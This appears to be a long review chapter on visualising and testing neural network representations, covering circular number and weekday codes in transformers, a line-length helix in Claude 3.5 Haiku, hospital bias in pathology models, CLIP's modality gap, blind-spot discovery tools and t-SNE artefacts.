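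Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed that a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers does addition modulo 113 in this way. They found the circles by applying a Fourier transform to the table of input vectors rather than by looking at a plot. The transform measures how strongly the table repeats at each frequency. At frequency $k$, each number is $k/113$ of a turn further around a circle than the one before. Only six of the 56 frequencies had any real strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The numbers therefore lie on five circles at once, in a different order on each.

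Using several circles makes the right answer stand out. On a single circle at frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.998. Adding the scores for the network's five frequencies, with equal weights, gives 5 for the right answer and −1.97 for an answer off by one.

If the network works this way, deleting the five frequencies should ruin its performance, while deleting everything else should not reduce it. The table shows the loss, a measure of error that would be 4.73 for random guessing.

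| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions (a sine and a cosine per frequency) in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |

Deleting even one of the five frequencies from the output scores significantly increased the loss. Deleting any other frequency did no harm.

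Nanda and colleagues then measured the network's performance at each stage of training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. The rotation mechanism grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while the network still failed on unseen examples. Its performance on those examples jumped only afterwards, as it lost what it had memorised. The input vectors also became concentrated on a few frequencies mainly in this last phase, which may be why Liu and colleagues saw no circle until their network could generalise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely, but notes that they usually have to understand the finished mechanism first.

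Networks whose input vectors form a perfect circle can add in different ways. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two methods that Zhong and others had reported in 2023. "Clock" networks add the angles, as above, while "pizza" networks add the vectors themselves. Modulo 12, the vectors for 9 and 5 add up to a vector of length 1 that points towards 7, halfway between them. The vectors for 8 and 6 add up to one that points in the same direction but has length 1.73. A plot of the input vectors looks the same for both methods, so researchers have to examine the later steps too.

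### Weekdays and months in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular representations in models trained on ordinary text. They grouped sparse autoencoder features for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA. At layer 7 of GPT-2, separate groups placed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. The circles were usually clearest on the second and third principal components, because the first mostly reflected how strongly the group was active.

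Next they gave the models 49 questions about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about as many as it would have got by guessing, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues plotted the hidden states of the day or month word. The points formed a circle in the top two principal components at many layers, including layer 5 of Llama for months and layer 30 of Mistral for weekdays. If a model uses a day's position on the circle to identify the day, moving Monday's point to Friday's position should produce the model's answer for Friday.

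### Moving a point on the circle

This test is possible because PCA is linear. Each axis of the plot is a direction in the original space, so a movement in the plot corresponds to a definite change in the hidden state. If the axes are $u_1$ and $u_2$, moving a point from $(s_1,s_2)$ to $(t_1,t_2)$ means replacing the hidden state $x$ with

$$x'=x+(t_1-s_1)\,u_1+(t_2-s_2)\,u_2$$

This leaves everything outside the plane of the plot unchanged. t-SNE has no such formula, so moving a point in its picture doesn't correspond to any particular change in the network. The Fourier transform is also linear, which is why Nanda and colleagues could delete one frequency without changing the rest.

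Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the top five principal components that placed the days of the week as close to a circle as possible. They then moved a prompt's point on the circle to another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts, to remove any other information about the original day. In the early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect weakened around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

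With five components and only seven days, a fitted map could come close to a circle for almost any order of the days. The plane from the sparse autoencoder allows much less freedom, since it has only two dimensions and nobody had fitted it to these prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, it worked nearly as well as the fitted map. After the change, the new answer scored on average 2.01 points higher than the original, compared with 2.58 points higher with the fitted map. When the researchers used both planes unchanged at layer 6, the new answer still scored 2.32 points higher with the autoencoder's plane, but the two answers scored about the same with the fitted one.

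They also moved the point to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle, up to twice its radius. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day.

### Does the model add months by turning?

Moving the point shows that the model reads the day or month from the circle, but it doesn't show that the model adds by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

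One sign of this is that information about the answer is present at the end of the prompt after layer 18, but a circle of answer months can't be found there reliably until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues also copied the part of the hidden state that holds the result from month questions into plain addition problems. For "six months after August", the model then wrote 14. Over 60% of these transfers produced the expected sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and none produced a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both stand for September. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the transferred sum was right 63% of the time.

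The model adds using circles that represent decimal numbers, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4 and 14 share a position on the circle with period 10 but have different positions on the circle with period 20. Feucht and colleagues found these circles with probes trained on plain addition, and traced most of the adding to 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Switching these off cut the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%.

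These results are compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the hidden state of the word for the day or month. The model could read August from a circle of months, convert it to 8 and then add. But someone who knew about the small networks and had seen only the circle would probably have guessed the wrong method of addition.

Models may learn the circle of months from their training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry produces circles in simpler word-vector models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. A model could therefore acquire a circle of months without using it for arithmetic, as GPT-2 seems to have done.

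### A ring or seven separate points?

Engels and colleagues also asked whether positions on the circle between two days mean anything. At layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay a little closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did, and the other days showed the same pattern. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences with a clock time and a day. They found the same kind of shift, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a weekday's hidden state along the ring, up to halfway to the next day, changed the time the model predicted for an event by about a minute at most. A move of the same size outside the plane of the ring changed it by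 one to two hours. The model represents the time of day mostly in directions that a plot of the ring leaves out.

They also moved the layer 2 hidden state around the ring at constant speed and recorded the effect at layer 28. The effect changed little near each of the seven days and quickly in between. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported that distances along such curves match the changes in the model's output. Gupta and colleagues agree that the output changes smoothly if one moves the hidden state at a late layer, but they think this is because little computation remains after that layer. The grid of positions that Engels and colleagues tried can't resolve the disagreement because it records only the model's top answer, which has to change in steps whether or not the underlying output changes smoothly.

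Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either. The points moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle, and that researchers added the curve between them. They caution that part of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, and that weekdays are already separate, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

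### A curve that counts characters

In a document with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line will break, although it receives tokens and can't see how long they are. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2025, examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

Before they made the picture, the researchers tried probes and interventions but made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They then found ten sparse features that each responded to a range of positions in the line, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, which suggested that the features marked out points along a continuous curve.

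To see the curve, they rewrapped ordinary prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the layer-2 hidden states of all tokens at the same position in the line and applied PCA to the 150 resulting averages. Six components held 95% of the variance, and the points formed a twisting curve like a helix when plotted on the first three. The 95% covers only the averages, so individual tokens may lie some way off the curve. Probes that estimated the position of single tokens had a typical error of about five characters.

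The model represents the count along a curve, but a simpler test could have suggested that it stores the count as a single number, because a probe that looked for position along one straight line explained 98.5% of the variation in position. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a curve in several dimensions can keep 150 positions distinct using vectors of similar length, and that the model can rotate it. On a straight line, the positions would either need very long vectors or lie too close together to tell apart.

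Some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step, use this rotation to detect the end of a line. The model has one curve for the current position and another for the line width. Such a head rotates one curve so that each position lines up with a slightly larger width, and it therefore responds most strongly when the line is nearly full. But a single head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that the model must have others, and they found heads with different offsets that together cover the whole range.

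They tested the curve itself in two ways. First, they deleted its subspace at an early layer, which had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Second, they took a sentence in which the line had used 42 of its 50 characters and the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the hidden states with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

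They also used their account to build a visual illusion for the model. Some of the heads that count from the last line break also respond to the symbols "@@", which mark positions in files that record changes to computer code. Inserting these symbols into the sentence about aluminum, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect were mostly symbols from computer code. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the last line break also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

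### Training a model towards the shape

Other researchers have since looked for the curve in models whose weights are public. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares several and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, where three components accounted for 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Deleting these three directions sharply increased line-breaking errors, while deleting three random ones had little or no effect.

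They then asked whether making the shape more regular would make the model better. For each count $v$, they computed the average position $\hat\mu_v$ of the hidden states along three chosen directions and trained a small set of added weights to bring it closer to a point $\mu_v$ on a perfect helix. The main part of the training objective was

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\frac{\|\hat\mu_v-\mu_v\|^2}{r_0^2}$$

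where $V$ is the number of counts and $r_0$ measures how spread out the averages were before training. A second part controlled how far single tokens could scatter around their average. Nothing in the objective depended on the model's answers. They did the same for questions about months, with the decimal circles that Feucht and colleagues had identified at layer 18 as the target.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Month questions answered correctly | Average line-break error |
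|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on the correct answers | 71.9% | 4.6 characters |
| Trained only on the shape | 73.3% | 7.3 characters |
| Original, with the shape copied from a trained version | 37.3% | 12.9 characters |

Training on the shape alone doubled the accuracy on month questions, even though the training covered sums only up to 24 and the test went up to 96. This supports the view that the model answers these questions with decimal circles. But the neater shape itself didn't cause the improvement. When Todd and colleagues gave the original model the improved circles or helix and changed nothing else, it did hardly any better (last row). On the month questions, they recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the original and trained models differed most, so the training must also have changed something important that the picture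 of the circles doesn't include.

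## Which faults have pictures exposed in other models, and how reliably?

Models that help diagnose cancer tend to group tissue images by the hospital they came from. Models that compare pictures with captions keep image vectors and caption vectors apart, although their designers wanted one shared space. Both patterns are easy to see in a projection, and measurements in the original space confirm them. Further experiments showed that grouping by hospital can cause wrong diagnoses, but researchers still disagree about whether the gap between pictures and captions is a fault.

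### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Pathologists look for cancer in thin slices of stained tissue. A *pathology foundation model* learns from large numbers of scanned slides, mostly without labels, and turns each small patch of a slide into a vector. Other developers train simple classifiers on these vectors, for example to recognise tumours. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves traces in the images unrelated to the patient's disease.

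In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested how much these traces affect the vectors, using 2,000 patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. They ran the patches through ten public models, projected each model's vectors with t-SNE, and coloured the same layout once by cancer type and once by centre. The points clustered somewhat by cancer type, but generally more by centre. With the model Phikon-v2, the centres were so well separated that a point's position in the plot predicted its hospital almost perfectly. Someone who had coloured the points only by cancer type could easily have missed this problem.

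Since t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, de Jong and colleagues also counted neighbours in the original space. For every patch, they took the 50 nearest patches by cosine distance and computed

$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type, summed over all patches}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre, summed over all patches}}$$

They called this ratio the *robustness index*. If 30 of the 50 neighbours share a patch's cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than Phikon, the model it was meant to improve on, which scored 0.84. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1.

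A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts in both sums. It pulls the ratio towards 1 without showing which of the two brought the patches together. PathoROB, a later benchmark from a team that included de Jong and Teuwen, therefore counts only neighbours that share one of the two:

$$\text{RI}=\frac{\sum_i \text{SO}_i}{\sum_i(\text{SO}_i+\text{OS}_i)}$$

Here $\text{SO}_i$ is the number of patch $i$'s neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital, and $\text{OS}_i$ is the number with another tissue class from the same hospital. Suppose that 25 of the 50 neighbours in the example share both properties, 5 share only the cancer type, 15 share only the hospital and 5 share neither. The old index is still 0.75, but the new one is 5/20, or 0.25.

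The PathoROB results appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped build the benchmark, reports that PathoROB covers 20 models, about 100,000 patches and 34 medical centres. Simple classifiers identified a patch's hospital from the vectors with 88 to 98% accuracy. The new index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), and models trained on more data tended to score higher.

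Phikon-v2 and Virchow2 differ especially clearly on Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node patches with and without breast cancer. In PathoROB's t-SNE plots, Phikon-v2's vectors split by hospital, while Virchow2's split into normal tissue and tumour, and then by hospital within each group. The index is about 0.8 for Virchow2 and 0.02 for Phikon-v2, which means that almost all the neighbours counted for Phikon-v2 came from the same hospital as the patch they were compared with but had a different diagnosis.

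Even so, Virchow2's vectors contain information about the hospital. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 models on Camelyon with a classifier that labels each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours. For every model, it recognised tumours with at least 93% accuracy and hospitals with at least 91%. As with languages in the middle layers of a language model, both kinds of information are present, and the plot mainly reflects which one influences the distances more.

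Grisi and colleagues also found a weakness in PathoROB's index. If none of a patch's neighbours shares exactly one of the two properties, the patch drops out of the calculation. On Camelyon, where the index used 11 neighbours, only 10 to 46% of the patches counted, and which ones depended on the model. Their alternative gives every patch a score:

$$m=\frac{d_{\text{OS}}-d_{\text{SO}}}{d_{\text{OS}}+d_{\text{SO}}}$$

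Each of the two distances is an average over the five nearest patches of that kind. A positive score means that tissue matters more than hospital. Virchow2's median score was 0.20, which means that, for a typical patch, patches of a different tissue from the same hospital were 1.5 times as far away as patches of the same tissue from other hospitals. Every model had some patches that scored zero or less. The share was 13% for Virchow2 and 99% for Hibou-L.

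The two measures rank the models in nearly the same order, so the older one is adequate for choosing a model, but it can't identify the patches most at risk. DINOv2, a general image model trained on ordinary photographs, does surprisingly well on both measures. Its score on PathoROB's index was 0.56 for Camelyon, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

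### From hospital clusters to wrong diagnoses

Clustering by hospital does harm only if a classifier relies on it. De Jong and colleagues took patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type and checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. They used only breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five hospitals. If the hospital made no difference, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own hospital. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

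The risk is greatest when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, for instance because one hospital supplied mostly tumours and another mostly healthy tissue. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

Grisi and colleagues measured this effect by training classifiers on datasets in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly linked. Models with lower median scores lost more accuracy. The rank correlation between the score and the accuracy retained was 0.88 to 0.93 on three collections, and 0.64 to 0.85 for hospitals or collections absent from the training data. The researchers biased these training sets on purpose, so the results don't show how often such errors happen in clinics.

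Several groups have tried to remove the hospital signature by standardising the colours of the images, or by adjusting the vectors afterwards so that hospitals have similar averages. BIFOLD reports that such methods reduce the errors substantially but don't eliminate them, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that combining the two kinds doesn't eliminate them either. De Jong and colleagues had expected this because hospitals treat different patients, so the directions that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode the disease, and removing one damages the other.

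Another option is to train the foundation model further. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues did this in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (2026), using a small set of added weights and heavily altered images, and saw fewer signs of dataset-specific information. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues fine-tuned ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87.

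Filiot and colleagues show the change in Phikon-v2 with PCA plots of Camelyon patches from five Dutch hospitals. Before the extra training, patches from three hospitals that used the same type of scanner formed a single cloud, while patches from the other two, which each used a different scanner, formed separate clouds. This suggests that scanners caused much of the separation, which the hospital labels alone would not have revealed. After the training, patches from different hospitals mixed, and tumour patches separated from normal ones.

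They also looked for clusters in the full space and compared them with the hospital and diagnosis labels using the *adjusted Rand index*, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. After the extra training, the clusters' agreement with the hospitals fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and their agreement with the diagnoses rose from 0.00 to 0.67. The extra training used no images from these five hospitals, so the model hadn't just learned to ignore their particular signatures.

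Removing the signature didn't remove useful information from the models. Their average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The method is less effective for some models, such as the original Phikon, whose index on Camelyon rose only from 0.01 to 0.24.

### A gap between images and captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Its training data consist of images with their captions. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with image vectors $x_i$ and caption vectors $y_i$ all scaled to length one, training reduces

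$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

together with a matching term in which each caption has to pick out its image. This *contrastive loss* is low when every image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. The *temperature* $\tau$ sets how much small differences matter. At CLIP's final value of 0.01, a caption whose cosine similarity is higher by 0.05 gets about 150 times the weight.

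In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) plotted CLIP's vectors with UMAP and found that images and captions occupied two completely separate regions. Long lines joined each image to its caption, though one might expect a photograph of a dog to be near the words "a photo of a dog". They saw the same *modality gap* in models that match text with videos or medical images, and in a model for amino-acid sequences.

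UMAP tends to add white space, so the picture couldn't show how large the gap between images and captions was. Liang and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors of 5,000 images and, separately, those of their captions, then measured the distance between the two averages in the original space. It was 0.82, while the maximum distance between two vectors of length one is 2.

"Mind the Gap" traces the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors partly to the networks' starting weights. Even before training, a network produces vectors that point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. In one image network with random weights, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for two inputs was 0.99. A UMAP plot of the same data passed through 25 randomly initialized versions of a network showed 25 separate clusters. The vectors from CLIP's two networks therefore start out in different places,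 and would do so even if both networks received the same kind of input.

Liang and colleagues found that moving CLIP's image and caption embeddings towards each other increased the contrastive loss at a low temperature, but this effect gradually disappeared as the temperature rose. They then trained two small versions of CLIP at the low temperature. In one, the gap between image and caption embeddings grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they had almost removed the gap before training, and it grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The starting weights therefore affect the size of the gap, but training can also create one.

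### Is the gap a fault?

CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck" and choosing the closest. A gap needn't interfere with this. If every caption vector $y_j$ moves by the same vector $v$, its similarity to the image $x$ becomes

$$x\cdot(y_j+v)=x\cdot y_j+x\cdot v$$

The last term is the same for all captions, so it does not change their ranking. The gap should matter more when searching a mixed collection of photographs and texts, where a written query could be closer to irrelevant texts than to the right photograph. Similarly, a Chinese question in multilingual search could bring up irrelevant Chinese passages.

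When Liang and colleagues changed the size of the gap, they also moved the image vectors and rescaled all the vectors to length one, so the rankings could change a little. They tried a range of shifts on five classification tasks. A smaller gap raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5%. On the other four tasks, the best shift raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, and on three of those it made the gap larger. These are the best results from each range, and every range included leaving the gap unchanged, so none could show a drop in accuracy.

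Liang and colleagues also counted how often CLIP's top label for a photograph of a face was offensive, such as "thief" or the name of an animal. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 lowered the rate or left it about the same for every racial group. For faces labelled white, it fell from 15.7% to 13.7%. An engineer who saw the UMAP plot and set out to close the gap might have made this problem worse. Liang and colleagues wrote that it wasn't clear that having no gap would be desirable.

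Later work has challenged their explanation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the suspected causes, including the separate starting cones, in an idealised experiment and still found a gap after training. It attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and proposes the name "contrastive gap". *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) traces the gap to the data instead. A caption usually mentions only part of what is in a photograph, and the image network has no information about which part, so its vector can't exactly match the caption's. In artificial data where both sides contained the same information, contrastive training closed the gap.

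The two results are hard to reconcile unless the experiments differed in some important way, perhaps in temperature, which Liang and colleagues had already found to matter. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible factors, including mismatched pairs and too little training, and points out that most studies tested their explanation on a small number of pairs.

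Research on the gap's effects has moved away from treating it as a simple defect. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) describes an earlier study in which closing the gap helped models match images with texts, while success at classification depended more on how evenly the vectors were spread. According to *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026), closing the gap leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged but makes the model's answers more stable when something disturbs the vectors. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (September 2026) finds that the gap's effect and the right remedy both vary by task.

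### Searching for blind spots

In both cases, the researchers already had the labels that revealed the pattern. An engineer often doesn't know which label to use, or has none. For example, a road sign detector may fail in snow, but the photographs may have no weather labels. The snowy photographs are then a *blind spot*, a group of inputs that share a trait people can describe and on which the model does much worse than elsewhere. Tools that search for blind spots are called *slice discovery* tools, since each group is a slice of the data.

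Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, built such a tool around a two-dimensional projection. Their method, PlaneSpot, works on one class of images at a time:

1. It takes the model's representation of each image from the layer before the output.
2. It reduces the representations to two dimensions with scvis, a relative of t-SNE that biologists use to find rare types of cell.
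3. It scales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1, and adds the model's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a weight, as a third coordinate.
4. It fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the points, using a statistical criterion to choose how many.
5. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

A cluster of 50 images with 40 errors scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, while a cluster of 10 images with 10 errors scores 1 × 10 = 10. The confidence coordinate helps separate images with similar representations when the model performs better on some than on others.

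To test the method on models with known blind spots, Plumb and colleagues generated simple pictures of coloured shapes. They trained networks to detect squares, but gave the wrong labels to chosen groups, such as all images with both a square and a circle. The networks failed on these groups and were about 99% accurate on the rest. They planted one to three blind spots in each of 100 models. They counted a blind spot as found if the method's groups together contained at least 80% of its images, including only groups in which at least 80% of the images belonged to that blind spot.

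They repeated the test with photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with planted blind spots such as "elephants with people". Because this task is harder, they lowered both thresholds to 50%. The table compares PlaneSpot with three earlier methods.

| Method | Representation it searches | Blind spots found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
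| Barlow | From a separate model trained to resist manipulated images | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | The tested model's own, in full | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP's, reduced to 128 dimensions with PCA | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | The tested model's own, reduced to two dimensions | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot's success shows that two dimensions can preserve enough information to find many planted faults. Reducing the dimensions may not be why it did better than Spotlight, because the two methods also form groups differently. All the methods became less reliable when a model had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one. On photographs with a single broad blind spot, Domino did better than PlaneSpot. Faults planted with wrong labels also may not resemble those that arise naturally.

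In these tests, an algorithm examined the layout instead of a person. In a small case study, Plumb and colleagues inspected such layouts themselves and found that several blind spots known from earlier research were visibly separate. Many were small clusters or had odd shapes that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss. This is a reason to have people inspect the layouts, but the researchers already knew which faults to expect.

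### Do such tools help people find faults?

A slice is only a set of images, and someone still has to work out from them where the model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), the same four researchers, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, tested this step in a controlled trial with 15 computer science students who had some experience of machine learning. Each student looked at 12 groups of COCO photographs without knowing whether Domino, PlaneSpot or a random draw from the model's errors had produced each group. For each one, they saw up to 20 images with the model's mistakes marked and described where they thought the model failed.

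The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
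|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blind spots than Domino, so good results on planted faults don't guarantee that people will learn more from a tool. Domino's use of CLIP may have helped. CLIP learned from captions, so it might group images in ways that are easier to describe, but the trial didn't test this.

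The students found the groups from both tools easier to describe than random errors, but groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to be described correctly. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. The tools select images that the model got wrong, so the sample can be misleading. If a model recognises 90% of zebras with people nearby, a tool that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the model fails on all such zebras.

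The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, each student gave a different description.

The students saw grids of photographs but never the two-dimensional layout, so the trial did not directly test whether looking at a projection helps. Plumb and colleagues had noted that several debugging programs show people such layouts, although nobody had systematically compared this with automatic clustering. Such programs have continued to appear. *VISLIX* (2025) mentions ESCAPE, which uses UMAP plots to look for misleading associations in image classifiers.

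Later evaluations haven't established whether people draw correct conclusions from these tools. *HiBug2* (2025) asked four specialists which of two tools they preferred, but didn't check whether their conclusions about the model were right. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports that PlaneSpot finds coherent groups in a collection of chest X-rays, but coherence didn't predict correctness in the students' trial. The experts who tried the tool in *VibE* (2025) found visual comparison useful for checking their ideas. *VibE* also warns that a layout may not match the original vectors, and recommends looking at sample images to see whether a group's members belong together.

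However, sample images can't correct for a tool that selects mostly errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats the output of slice discovery as hypotheses and presents a separate tool to test them. Given a description such as "stop signs in snow", the separate tool searches for every matching example, including those the model got right, so that the engineer can measure the error rate for the whole group.

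## When does a picture show structure that the data do not have?

A cluster in a layout can come from the projection method instead of the network. Researchers have run these methods on artificial data with known structure to learn which features of a picture to distrust. They have also proved limits on what the methods can show.

### Clusters and rings in artificial data

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg and colleagues made three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another. At perplexity 50, t-SNE got the relative distances between clusters about right, but at lower perplexities the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried reproduced the distances well. A perplexity that works for one data set may therefore fail for another.

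They also drew 500 points at random from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. The cloud has no clusters, but the picture showed many at perplexity 2. At that setting, t-SNE uses only about two neighbors for each point, so it groups points that are close by chance. At perplexity 30 the points spread out evenly, which is accurate because points from such a cloud are all roughly the same distance from one another.

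Another example has two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions, both with the same centre, but one 50 times as spread out as the other. At perplexity 30, t-SNE correctly placed the tight group inside the loose one, but drew the tight group far too large. At perplexity 50, it drew the loose group as a ring, although the group's points surround the tight group in all 50 dimensions. Someone who saw only that picture could easily conclude that the points lie along a closed curve. The circles of weekdays and months in language models can't have arisen this way, because they appeared in PCA plots, and PCA would flatten a group like the loose one into a filled blob.

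Stopping too early also creates false shapes. After 10 to 120 steps, two round clusters could look like thin lines or single points.

### How weak clusters can look strong

A careful user can avoid a very low perplexity and an unfinished run. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can exaggerate clusters at any perplexity, because its output stays the same if we add a constant $C$ to every squared distance. In the formula for the neighbour probabilities, the constant becomes a factor that cancels:

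$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}=p_{j|i}$$

That is why B kept 98% of A's neighbour probability in the three-point example when each squared distance grew by 100. The perplexity depends only on these probabilities, so the program will choose the same scale. But the three points now form an almost equilateral triangle, with sides of 10.05, 10.44 and 10.49.

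We can construct such data by giving every point an extra dimension of its own and moving it $\sqrt{C/2}$ along that dimension. Any two points then differ by $\sqrt{C/2}$ in two new dimensions, which adds exactly $C$ to their squared distance. Random noise in many dimensions has nearly the same effect, because it moves the points in nearly perpendicular directions.

To measure how much weaker the clusters become, Bergam and colleagues use the *silhouette score*. For point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its score is

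$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

and the score of a data set is the average over all points. A score near 1 means tight, distant clusters, 0 means no separation, and a negative score means that clusters overlap. Suppose every point is at distance 2 from the members of its own cluster and 10 from those of the other. The score is 0.8. If we add 1,000 to every squared distance, the distances become 31.7 and 33.2 and the score drops to about 0.04. Adding 10,000 instead lowers it to 0.005. The t-SNE picture is the same in all three cases.

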